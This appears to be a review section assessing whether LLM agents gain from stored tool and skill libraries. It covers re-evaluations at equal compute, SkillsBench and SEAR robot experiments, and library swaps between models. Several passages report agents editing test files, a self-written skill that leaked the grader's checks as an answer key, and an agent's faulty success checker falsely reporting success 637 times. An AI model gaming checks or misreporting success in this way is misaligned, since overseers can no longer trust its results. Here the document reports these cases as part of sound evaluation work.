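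They also reran TroVE on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question, five of which use the library. They replaced those five with extra attempts of the other kinds, which have no access to the library. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and two of the increases were statistically significant. In number theory, for example, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry.

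*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) later repeated the LEGO-Prover analysis, running the system with newer models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. Over three runs, GPT-4o-mini solved 189 problems, and 13 of its proofs contained an exact copy of a stored lemma. For all three models, no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of more than one problem.

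They also looked for looser reuse, in which the prover adapts a lemma. For each lemma and proof, they calculated what share of the lemma's words they would have to delete or replace to make it appear in the proof. Lemmas that the prover had seen were closer to its proofs than other lemmas from the library, so the prover was probably drawing on them. But the lemmas it had seen were no more likely than others to resemble the proofs of two different problems. LEGO-Prover seems to store lemmas that suit the problem it wrote them for but that other problems do not need.

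### Comparisons at equal cost

The LEGO-Prover paper compares its system with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library, in which the model translates the written proof directly into Isabelle. Both systems had the same number of proof attempts, but this count leaves out the evolver, which runs at the same time as the prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimate that a LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with the two GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

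The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved, averaged over three trials. The researchers used only part of the test set for the two more expensive models.

| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

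With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover is ahead of Draft-Sketch-Prove when both get the same number of attempts, but level or behind when both cost the same. The equal-cost test gives LEGO-Prover only nine attempts per problem with GPT-4o and four with o3-mini, which may be too few to build a good library. The researchers therefore also let Draft-Sketch-Prove run until it had cost about as much as a full run of LEGO-Prover. Draft-Sketch-Prove matched LEGO-Prover throughout with GPT-4o and did much better with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers could not afford to extend the o3-mini run that far.

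TroVE's advantage on MATH came from making more attempts at each question. Its developers reported that it answered 20% of the questions correctly, against 12% for the same model, CodeLlama, with only built-in functions. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) found that CodeLlama scores about 12% with one attempt per question. With 15 attempts, as many as TroVE has, CodeLlama scored 24%, compared with 22% for TroVE when they reran it.

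They then corrected a mistake in TroVE's code. The code picked one program from each of three groups of five and then chose among those three, instead of holding a single vote over all 15, which made a correct answer less likely to be chosen. Correcting the mistake raised TroVE to 25%. Its remaining lead of one point was not statistically significant.

The method of choosing among answers mattered much more than the library. If a perfect judge had picked a correct answer whenever the 15 included one, TroVE would have solved 44% of the problems and CodeLlama without a library 43%. With voting, each scored about 19 points lower. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that TroVE's answers were slightly more varied, with an average of 5.5 different ones per question against 4.8. That variety could help a system with a better way of choosing, but it may come from the three kinds of prompt rather than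 from stored functions.

### Where reuse is more likely

Mathematics problems may be a poor test of tool libraries. After looking through the MATH questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that they are too diverse for shared functions to help, and that standard Python packages already cover what the questions have in common. For example, a model does not need a stored test for prime numbers if it can import one or write it in a line. A stored tool is more likely to help the librarian's agent, which meets the same unusual file format every week. The experiment in which GPT-4 wrote tools for GPT-3.5 Turbo was also designed so that tools would be reused.

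The choice of models may also weaken these studies. Sesterhenn and colleagues tested only a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, and a more capable model might write more general tools. But capability may not be enough, since o3-mini reused nothing across its 20 successful proofs.

A third reply is that a comparison at equal compute counts all the compute used to build the library but leaves out any benefits after the experiment ends. This objection is fair if later tasks use the tools. It is weak for LEGO-Prover, because a longer run would mostly have added lemmas that no later proof needed.

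Some positive results also hold in fairer comparisons. For example, Voyager did better than a copy without its library, and EvoLib beat repeated sampling when both used the same number of tokens, though neither result isolates the effect of stored tools. Sesterhenn and colleagues remain optimistic about agents that carry out long tasks, where a tool can replace many steps. The negative results are strong evidence about two mathematics systems and a reason for caution about any study that does not match budgets, but they do not show that tool libraries fail in general.

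### Writing a tool and keeping it

A tool can be useful even if the agent deletes it an hour later. For example, a search program that skips irrelevant folders saves several steps each time the agent searches the same project. The value of a library is what the agent gains beyond this short-term use.

Live-SWE-agent provides evidence about whether writing tools helps. Xia and colleagues built it on mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives a model only a command line. They added instructions to write tools and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. The table shows the percentage of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that each model resolved, and the average cost per issue.

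| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per issue, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | $0.04, $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | $0.28, $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | $0.56, $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | $0.46, $0.48 |

These gains are unlikely to come from extra attempts or a larger budget, because the agent submitted one solution per issue and the cost barely changed for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Luck is harder to rule out. With 500 issues, a single score typically varies by about two points by chance, so a gain of three or four points for one model would be weak evidence. Four gains together are more convincing, though the models all worked on the same issues. Xia and colleagues also reused earlier results for the comparison agents where they could, so some runs may have taken place under slightly different conditions.

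It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the tools themselves. In a test on 50 of the issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet resolved 62% without instructions to write tools, 64% with the instructions alone, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminders. The reminders increased the average number of tools only from 2.92 to 3.28 per issue. They may have led to better tools, or helped by making the model stop and review its work. The experiment did not include an agent that received reminders to reflect but could not write tools, a comparison that would help to separate these explanations.

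Small tests like this one can mislead. On the same 50 issues, GPT-5-mini fell from 60% to 58% when it could write tools, a difference of one issue, although it gained 3.2 points on the full set. GPT-5-Nano's drop from 44% to 14% is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. Xia and colleagues found that the model did not understand the purpose of writing tools and often got stuck in a loop.

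Xia and colleagues did not test whether saving the tools for later issues would help. VESTA, an agent that fits statistical models to data, allows a more direct comparison between writing tools and keeping them (Rudman, Divekar and colleagues, *VESTA*, 2026). The agent writes programs that plot the data or run statistical tests. A model that can read images then examines the results and proposes a better fit.

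To test whether keeping tools helps, the researchers had VESTA work through 50 datasets in sequence, saving its tools as it went. It ended with only four different tools. They then compared several versions of the agent on 50 new datasets, so familiarity with the tasks cannot explain the results. The score is the divergence between the fitted distribution and the true one, where 0 means they are identical.

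| Tools at the start | New tools during the test | Average divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four saved tools | Not allowed | 0.123 |
| Four saved tools | Allowed | 0.115 |
| None | Allowed and kept | 0.124 |
| None | Allowed but discarded | 0.120 |
| Tools written by experts | Not allowed | 0.129 |
| Tools written by experts | Allowed | 0.106 |

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from writing new tools and that accumulated tools alone gave no measurable benefit. The agent with saved tools and the agent with expert tools both did better when allowed to write new ones. But they report that the differences among the main versions were not statistically significant, so even the benefit of writing tools is uncertain in this study.

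The differences between VESTA's agents are too small to show whether keeping tools helped or harmed it. Among agents that could write tools, the one that started with four saved tools scored 0.115 (lower is better), and the one that started with none and discarded whatever it wrote scored 0.120. An agent that started with none and kept its new tools scored 0.124. A library of four tools is also a weak test of what a large one could do.

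### Skills that people write and skills that models write

The largest gains in this area come from skills that people prepared. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, such as analyzing flood records and auditing software. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, and every combination improved. *SoK* (2026) reports a gain of 16.2 points for an earlier version of the benchmark.

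Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the average success rate by 1.3 points in the earlier version. In the current version, Li and colleagues tested such skills with three combinations, and success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

This result is weaker evidence against learning from experience than it may seem. The model wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task, under instructions not to solve it directly. It could look at the files, but otherwise had to rely on its existing knowledge. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with the new skills. The librarian's agent, by contrast, wrote its parser while looking for a real bug and saw the parser work.

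The content of the skills was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues examined a sample of attempts by two of the combinations. In 10 of 12, the agent never mentioned or opened the skills, so their content could not have affected the outcome. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task. Some skills were bad, such as one for measuring vital signs from radar data, which included a script whose checks were too loose to reject the implausible results it produced.

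The clearest success for a self-written skill came from leaked information. The model wrote the skill in the environment where the grader would later run, and the skill listed the exact faulty components of a web application and the page elements the grader would check. It was effectively an answer key for that task, so it would have been of little use on another.

Human-written skills can have a milder form of the same problem. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) compared the instructions, skills and grading code for the SkillsBench tasks. In three tasks, the skill supplied a requirement or definition that the instructions left out. One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. The distance varies by hundreds of kilometers depending on the map projection, and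 only the skill named the projection that the grader used. The success rate on the three tasks rose from 5.0% without skills to 79.6% with them.

An agent that improves on such a task may have learned a useful procedure, found out how the grader works, or both. Without these three tasks, the average gain in Zhang and Long's data falls from 18.7 points to 16.1, so most of the benefit remains, though they did not check every task exhaustively. The best control would be to put the missing requirements in both groups' instructions, and Zhang and Long have published suggested changes to do this.

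They also show how luck can look like good management of a library. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, with or without a certain skill. Someone checks the records and loads the skill only where the agent failed without it. This keeps the passes and replaces the failures with new attempts, half of which succeed, so the recorded success rate rises from 50% to 75%.

A rule of this kind appeared to gain two to three points in the SkillsBench records. When Zhang and Long randomly shuffled the labels marking which runs had skills, which removes any real effect, the apparent gain was four to seven points. On runs not used to make the decision, the rule gave no significant improvement. A tool library can show the same false gain if the same runs are used to choose which tools to keep and to measure their benefit.

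Most of these results do not separate code from advice, because SkillsBench's skills can contain both. Li and colleagues sampled over 767,000 publicly available skills and found that 59.9% consisted of a single instruction file, with no separate code for an agent to run. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) gives limited evidence on the value of code. It ran 5,280 evaluations on financial tasks in each condition and scored them from 0 to 1. Skills that people prepared raised the average score by 0.162, while skills that models wrote raised it by only 0.005, which is compatible with no effect.

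The gains from prepared skills were 0.278 in portfolio construction and 0.218 in risk management, where the skills included tested programs for the calculations, but only 0.054 in fundamental analysis. Working code is a plausible reason for the difference, but these kinds of task also differ in other ways. A better test would compare the same skills with and without their programs.

### Skills written after a first attempt

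*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can learn from its own work. Agents attempted 100 tasks, most of which contain five to ten related problems, under three conditions. In the first, the agent solved the task directly. In the second, it wrote skills before it started, which were instruction files that could also include scripts. In the third, it solved the task once, wrote skills based on that attempt, and then solved the task again in a fresh workspace.

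The table gives average scores, in percent, for five models in an agent system called nanobot.

| Model | No skills | Skills written before | Skills written after a first attempt | Number of skills, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.13 | 96.73 | 96.17 | 101, 100 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.45 | 59.90 | 54.33 | 70, 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.77 | 4.80 | 0.99 | 27, 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 90.97 | 92.90 | 94.50 | 99, 99 |
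| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.71 | 87.41 | 89.77 | 100, 82 |

The collapse in DeepSeek's score after a first attempt is probably not evidence about skills, because the model had not written any. The same is true of two similar collapses in a second agent system, OpenClaw. Something else in the process seems to have failed.

For the other four models in nanobot, skills from a first attempt changed the score by between −2.1 and +3.5 points. Each condition was run only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The experiment should also have favored the skills, because the agent repeated the same task and the model that wrote the skills saw details of how the first attempt had been graded. Even a clear gain would therefore not have shown whether the skills could help with a new task.

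The process also used many more tokens than solving the task directly. MiniMax-M2.7, which gained most, used nearly four times as many across the first attempt, the writing of the skills and the second attempt. A fair comparison would let the agent use those tokens for further attempts without skills. Peng and colleagues conclude that agents should write skills only when the result justifies the extra tokens.

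### Gains from rules instead of programs

A system can pass most of these controls and still improve for reasons unrelated to tools. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a process that revises a coding agent's harness while the model's weights stay fixed. The process can edit the system prompt, a memory of lessons, the tools, and "hooks" that give guidance in particular situations. They applied it to all 24 combinations of eight programming languages and three models.

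For each combination, the process made three rounds of changes based on 20 software issues, and the researchers then tested the result on 50 others. During the test, every harness had the same step and cost limits and attempted each issue three times. Familiar issues and extra attempts in the test therefore cannot explain the gains, although the limits did not cover the earlier rounds of revision.

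The revised harness beat the minimal one it started from in most combinations of model and language. It matched or beat the human-designed mini-SWE-agent in 14 of the 24. There was almost no gain in Python with any model, or with GPT-5-mini in any language.

Yang and colleagues traced many of the gains to fewer avoidable mistakes. Agents had edited test files, which then conflicted with the grader's tests and could make a correct repair fail. They had also submitted code that did not compile, or submitted without running the relevant test. Code that did not compile made up 70% of the detected mistakes in C++, but less than 10% in Go. In Python, the models already avoided most of these mistakes, so the process had little to improve.

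The remedies for these mistakes were rules, such as never changing the test files and checking that the code compiles before submitting it. The agent could already compile code and run tests from its command line. It needed a reminder to do so, which can be a single sentence in the prompt. So even when a system is free to write tools, written advice can produce most of an improvement that requires no change to the model's weights and holds up on new tasks and at an equal test budget.

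## Which models gain, and whether they can use each other's tools

A library that helps one model may not help another. To benefit, a model has to find the right entry, use it properly, and face tasks it would fail without the library. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the benefit varies between models on robot tasks, controlling for extra attempts, familiar tasks and luck.

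### Robot agents with and without a library

In SEAR (Self-Evolving Agentic Robotics), an agent receives a robot task in a simulator, such as putting a banana in a bowl. It writes a Python program to control the robot, runs it, looks at what went wrong and revises it. When the time is up, the program runs without the language model from ten starting positions that the agent has never seen, and a separate judge counts the successes. The system saves useful functions and notes from the best program to a library. The agent takes this library to its next task, while the model's weights stay the same.

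The 330 tasks fall into five groups:

- robosuite has 7 basic tasks, such as lifting a cube.
- LIBERO has 40 household tasks.
- LIBERO-PRO has 160 variations on the LIBERO tasks, with different wording, objects, layouts or goals.
- LIBERO-RIG has 18 LIBERO tasks, each with a hidden hardware fault, such as a moved camera.
- RoboLab has 105 tasks in cluttered scenes, in a different simulator.

An agent with a library works through robosuite, LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO in that order, then either LIBERO-RIG or RoboLab. It has two hours for each RoboLab task and one hour for every other task. An agent without a library has the same time but starts each task from scratch. A third version, "best of three", also has no library, but it splits the time into three fresh attempts and keeps the program that does best on a set of validation positions. Wang and colleagues ran the versions with and without a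 library three times for nearly every model and group.

These versions let them divide the library agent's lead over best of three into two parts:

library − best of three = (no library − best of three) + (library − no library)

The first bracket is the session term, which is what one long session adds over three short ones. The second is the library term. On RoboLab, for example, Kimi-k3 scored 51.9% with a library, 30.1% without one and 6.4% with best of three. The library agent's lead of 45.5 points over best of three consists of a session term of 23.7 and a library term of 21.8. Anyone who compared only the library agent with best of three would credit the library with all 45.5 points, more than twice what it contributed.

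The session term depends mainly on how long a model takes to first succeed. GPT-5.6-sol's first success on RoboLab took a median of 21 minutes, well within the 40 minutes of a short attempt, and its best of three short attempts beat its long session by 1.6 points. Kimi-k3 needed 88 minutes, and it submitted a program in only 10% of its short attempts, compared with 68% of its long sessions. Claude Opus 5 lost 66 points on LIBERO-RIG when it had to split its hour into 20-minute attempts, because its first success typically took 28 minutes. Repeated attempts are therefore a fair control only if each one is long enough for the model to succeed.

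### Where the library helped

The table shows each model's success rate without a library, in percent, with the library term in brackets.

| Model | robosuite | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-RIG | RoboLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8 (+3.3) | 95.2 (−0.8) | 93.0 (−1.2) | 96.7 (+0.3) | 61.9 (+6.1) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 89.0 (−4.2) | 87.1 (+1.2) | 83.1 (+5.3) | 88.0 (+3.5) | 46.9 (−4.5) |
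| Kimi-k3 | 76.2 (+11.9) | 77.8 (0.0) | 78.3 (+2.2) | 72.0 (+22.4) | 30.1 (+21.8) |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 70.5 (+7.1) | 71.4 (+11.0) | 63.5 (+12.7) | 36.7 (+46.6) | 18.3 (+2.0) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 70.0 (+7.0) | 59.3 (+6.6) | 57.5 (+18.0) | 77.8 (+10.8) | 23.1 (+4.1) |

DeepSeek-v4-flash's gain on RoboLab was measured on only the first 58 tasks, because its supplier retired the model during the experiment. Its successor, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, did the LIBERO-RIG tasks.

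The library added an average of 0.9 points where a model already scored above 80% without it, 12.0 points between 30 and 80%, and 3.0 points below 30%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a library helps most in the middle range. The evidence is weaker for the bottom group, which has only two combinations of model and task group, than for the top group, which has eight. Kimi-k3's score of 30.1% on RoboLab is barely in the middle group. If it had been in the bottom group, the average gain there would have been 9.3 points, close to the 11.3 points left in the middle group.

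A sixth model, Inkling-small, provides some further evidence of a lower limit. It solved 25% of the robosuite tasks and 6% of the LIBERO tasks, and in one run it went 29 tasks in a row without producing a valid program. Because it rarely succeeded, it had little to save, and after 47 tasks its three libraries held 0, 6 and 2 functions. The researchers then withdrew it from the comparison.

Even in the middle, the library term ranged from −4.5 to +46.6 points. The largest gain, by Gemini-3.6-flash on LIBERO-RIG, comes from only two runs with a library, and their scores were far apart.

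To check that the gains were not luck, the researchers compared runs with a library to an ordinary rerun. For each of 1,510 pairs of a model and a task, excluding LIBERO-RIG, they used two of the three runs without a library as a baseline. They then compared how often a run with a library and the third run without one beat that baseline. Where both baseline runs had failed completely, the run with a library had some success in 32.5% of cases and the third run in 22.5%. Where the baseline had some success, the run with a library beat it in 33.7% of cases and the third run in 26.1%. The run with a library was also about 9 percentage points less likely than the third run to fall below the baseline. These differences of 8 to 10 points are in how often a run did better or worse than the baseline, not in the success rate itself.

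It is less clear how much of this help came from executable tools. Opus 5 used its library as a store of code. In the first half of RoboLab, its programs imported 202 different functions a total of 660 times. DeepSeek-v4-flash had the largest gain of any model on LIBERO-PRO, but only 34% of its programs there imported any library code. It seems to have learned from reading the library instead, perhaps from notes such as how far to lower the gripper around a box of a given height.

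### Swapping libraries between models

GPT-5.6-sol did worse on RoboLab with its own library than without one. Its library mostly held recipes for locating objects, with few ways of checking a grasp. In the failures the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6-sol had reused thresholds and offsets from earlier tasks, then kept adjusting them after they failed in a new scene. Kimi-k3's library instead accumulated general routines for controlling the gripper. In one task, the program Kimi-k3 wrote without a library closed the gripper on a banana at the wrong angle and failed from all ten starting positions. With the library, its program called a function saved from an earlier banana task, which finds the banana's long axis and grips across it. This program succeeded from all ten positions.

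To separate the library's effect from the model's, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol libraries that other models had written. Before each task, it received the library as it stood when the other model reached that task, so nothing in the library came from that task or later ones. GPT-5.6-sol attempted all 105 RoboLab tasks three times with each library and added nothing to them.

| Library that GPT-5.6-sol used | Success rate on RoboLab (%) |
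|---|---|
| None | 46.9 |
| Its own | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3's | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 5's | 60.6 |

With Opus 5's library, GPT-5.6-sol scored nearly as high as Opus 5 did without a library (61.9%). A model can evidently also write useful tools for a model that is better at the task. Without a library, Kimi-k3 is much worse at these tasks than GPT-5.6-sol, but Kimi-k3's library raised GPT-5.6-sol's score by 8.8 points.

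The swap used only one recipient and one library from each donor, so a second library from the same donor might have done better or worse. It also moved functions and notes together, so it does not show which helped. Opus 5's library may include knowledge that only a simulator provides, because Opus 5 read the files that describe the scene in 1,533 of its 1,743 RoboLab runs. The rules allowed this, but a real robot cannot look up an object's shape before picking it up.

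### How far the skills carry

Wang and colleagues also tested Opus 5's programs at increasing distances from the tasks it had practiced.

| Test | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Practiced tasks, new starting positions | 87.8 |
| Practiced tasks, changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7 |
| New tasks, same simulator | 33.3 |
| New tasks, new simulator | 28.7 |

Besides distance, a difference in test conditions contributed to this fall. For practiced tasks, Opus 5 had the instructions and the judge's feedback while it wrote its programs. For new tasks, it explored the scenes with its old library but without instructions or feedback, then received the instructions and wrote one final program. With instructions, feedback and a library, Opus 5 scored 68.0% on RoboLab, so the 28.7% is weak evidence of how much the library would help an agent that can practice normally in a new simulator.

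Some of the failures happen because the programs assume that the camera has not moved. They find an object in the camera image and convert its position in the image into a position in the room, so if the camera has moved, the robot reaches for the wrong place. Programs that Opus 5 had written for LIBERO succeeded only 9% of the time when the camera was moved or its lens changed. They succeeded 90% of the time under the seven faults that did not change that camera, because they look for the object again before each movement and so correct many errors.

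The functions that carried over to the new simulator were general ones for moving the arm and grasping, not solutions to particular tasks. Opus 5 used 12 such functions in about half of its RoboLab programs, and Kimi-k3 used 14 in about two fifths. GPT-5.6-sol imported functions from the old simulator only three times, and the other two models never did. Opus 5 wrote one function to pick up a bowl by its rim, because the bowl was wider than the gripper, and 66 later programs imported it.

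A further test, based on one run, suggests that stored code lets an agent recombine what it can already do, but gives it almost no ability to do anything else. As Opus 5 explored RoboLab without instructions, the researchers saved its general-purpose program at four points and tested each version on the same tasks. In 12 scenes that the agent had never explored, success rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. The last version averaged 52% success on unexplored tasks that needed only routines already shown to work elsewhere, but 1% on those that needed a routine never shown to work, such as taking an object out of a container.

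The researchers also tested agents on real robots, where Opus 5 scored 35.6%. This score doesn't measure transfer, because each agent began with an empty library and practiced the same five tasks on which it was tested. The results do show that a program that succeeds during practice can still fail in testing. Six practice runs ended early after ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes, which a person set up. During practice, the agents reset the scene themselves between attempts and rarely created difficult starting positions. In a task where the robot has to push a T-shaped block into an outline, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

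### A faulty success detector

An agent that explores without a judge has to decide for itself whether it has succeeded. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a function to check whether an object was in the right place, and calibrated it on 16 attempts. In the three attempts that failed, the object had not moved, so the calibration included no example of an object that moved to the wrong place.

The function went on to report success 699 times, and 637 of those reports (91%) were wrong. Because the agent stopped as soon as the function reported success, those 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also recorded the function's result in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session. This run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup but without the function scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with the same setup can differ widely by chance, but the logs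 show that the false reports stopped the agent from trying again.

### Do better models write better updates?

The swap combines the ability to write something useful with the ability to use it, and Lin and colleagues measured the two separately. To compare writers, they had seven models take turns as the evolver, which revises the harness, while three other models or copies of the same ones did the tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SkillsBench and MCP-Atlas, which contains 500 requests that require calls to several real software services.

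The evolvers' updates were about equally useful. On each benchmark, the average gain across the three task-solving models was at most 3.1 points larger with the best evolver than with the worst. No evolver was best on every benchmark. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified and last on MCP-Atlas. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. For one SkillsBench task, processing a log of computing jobs, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same five steps. Either skill raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.67 to 1.

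If this result holds generally, it weakens one possible route to recursive self-improvement. A model that gets better at its tasks would not automatically get better at writing the next update, so gains on tasks would not lead to further gains.

But the evolvers could change only skills, prompts and memories, so the experiment did not test tool-writing. The evolvers' averages are also close partly because two of the three task-solving models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, gained little on SWE-bench Verified whichever evolver they had. For Sonnet 4.6 on SkillsBench, the best and worst evolvers were 9.3 points apart, although with only 86 tasks, much of that difference may be chance.

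### Why the swap gave larger differences

In SEAR, GPT-5.6-sol's score varied by 18 points depending on which model had written its library, which seems to conflict with the other study's spread of 3.1 points. Most of the 18-point range comes from GPT-5.6-sol's own library, which may have been unusually bad. Its scores with the two donor libraries were only 4.9 points apart. In both studies, a model's success at tasks was a poor guide to the value of the tools it wrote. In SEAR, for example, Kimi-k3's library helped a model that was better at the tasks than Kimi-k3 was.

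The remaining difference probably has more than one cause. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the evolver worked from a record of what another agent had done. In SEAR, each model built its library from its own practice, and the models practiced very differently. Opus 5 made about 196 tool calls in a two-hour RoboLab session, many of them to measure objects and run the simulator, while GPT-5.6-sol made about 60. SEAR therefore compares how well models gather evidence as well as how well they write it up.

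Code may also magnify differences between the models that write it. A capable model can fill in a missing step in written instructions or ignore a bad one, but a function does the same thing whoever calls it, so the next user inherits its careful measurement or wrong threshold. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the swapped libraries contained notes as well as code.

The libraries also differed in maturity. Lin and colleagues scored each task while the harness was still growing, so their results include early tasks, when the evolvers had written little or nothing. The libraries in the swap already drew on 207 tasks before RoboLab began. A better test would have several models write executable tools from the same record of attempts, then try every finished library with every model.

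### From stronger models to weaker ones

Other studies gave one model's skills to several others. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with executable tools. GPT-4o looked for patterns shared by many successful attempts, such as going to each place in turn, opening it if it is closed, and taking the object once it appears. It wrote each pattern as a Python function and kept it only if it worked on further tasks. The researchers then gave the finished library, unchanged, to six models.

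The tests used new tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with the library.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2, 91.0 | 10.1, 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5, 98.5 | 21.2, 23.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6, 94.8 | 18.0, 18.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0, 98.5 | 32.5, 37.0 |
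| GPT-5-mini | 91.8, 98.5 | 32.5, 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3, 99.3 | 23.9, 29.1 |

On ALFWorld, the weakest models gained most. With the library, Qwen3.5-9B outperformed GPT-4o without it. Qwen's average number of turns per task also fell from 10.8 to 3.4, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain its gain. The library was easy to use, with only five functions, and each call GPT-4o made to one replaced an average of 5.6 basic actions. On WebArena the gains were smaller, and 21.5% of GPT-4o's function calls produced an error.

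GPT-4o succeeded on 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks when the library described its procedures in words and 99.3% when it stored the same procedures as code, a difference of three tasks out of 134. Guo and colleagues report this comparison only for GPT-4o, which was already close to perfect. Code might matter more for a small model that struggles to follow a long procedure, as it did when GPT-3.5 Turbo used functions written by GPT-4.

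Written skills can give the opposite result. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a strong model gains a lot from a skill, while a weak model gains little from the same skill or does worse with it. The paper suggests that the strong model supplies steps the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file before changing it and checking the result afterwards.

Lan and colleagues rewrite the skill and leave the weak model's weights unchanged. One model labels each step in the strong and weak agents' attempts as preparation, main action, checking, error recovery or output. Another lines up the two sequences and looks for steps that the weak agent left out, did badly or did in the wrong order. A third edits the skill, for instance by making a check compulsory, and the weak agent tries again. After several rounds, the system keeps the version that did best on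 separate validation tasks. Lan and colleagues report that the rewritten skills raised weak agents' pass rates on three benchmarks and also helped the strong agent. Part of the weak agents' difficulty therefore comes from how people or models write the skills. A function like those in SKILL-DISCO avoids some of this difficulty, because the steps are in the code.

Written advice can still help a weak model a great deal. In *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026), a model that fails a task gets a short written correction from an author model that has seen the right answer. The system keeps the correction only if the model then solves the task on a second try. It combines corrections into a more general skill only if that skill still works on the tasks the corrections came from. Qwen3.5-9B's average score on four sets of reasoning tasks rose by 26.3 points with skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and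 by 20.8 points with skills written by GPT-5.4.

The stronger author was therefore not the better donor, which fits the finding of Lin and colleagues. Skills from a related model may be easier to follow, but an experiment with only two authors cannot show this. He and Yang also do not report how much the scores vary between runs, so the 5.5-point gap between the donors may not be reliable.

### Why the middle often gains most

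Lin and colleagues found a similar mid-range pattern when they compared how much different models benefit from an updated harness. The table shows each model's success rate with the original harness, in percent, and its gain in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 (+4.4) | 0.0 (+5.8) | 3.6 (+1.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 (+19.3) | 4.7 (+1.1) | 25.0 (+4.3) |
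| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 (+15.8) | 0.0 (+7.0) | 28.0 (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 (+2.4) | 5.8 (+15.1) | 42.4 (+3.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 (+2.8) | 24.4 (+3.5) | 54.0 (+3.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 (+2.6) | 25.6 (+5.8) | 61.0 (+3.6) |

Each gain is the best of the three obtained with different evolvers, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. Haiku 4.5 gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with one evolver, but its score fell slightly with the other two. The large gains of the middle models are more reliable, since with every evolver Qwen3-235B gained at least 17 points on the same benchmark and GPT-OSS-120B at least 11.

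However, a starting score alone does not predict how much a model will gain, because the range of scores that counts as the middle varies. The models that gained most on SWE-bench Verified started at 21% and 26%, which would put them in SEAR's bottom group.

A simple calculation shows why a peak in the middle is common. Let b be the share of tasks that a model solves alone, u the chance that it calls or follows the right stored item, and h the chance that doing so turns a failure into a success. If stored items never do harm, the gain is

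(1 − b) × u × h

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 40% for every model. A weak model that solves 5% of tasks alone and uses the right item 4% of the time gains about 1.5 points. A middling model that solves 45% alone and uses the right item 60% of the time gains about 13 points. A strong model that solves 95% alone and uses the right item 75% of the time also gains about 1.5 points. If using an item also makes the strong model fail 2% of the time on tasks it would have solved alone, its gain almost disappears.

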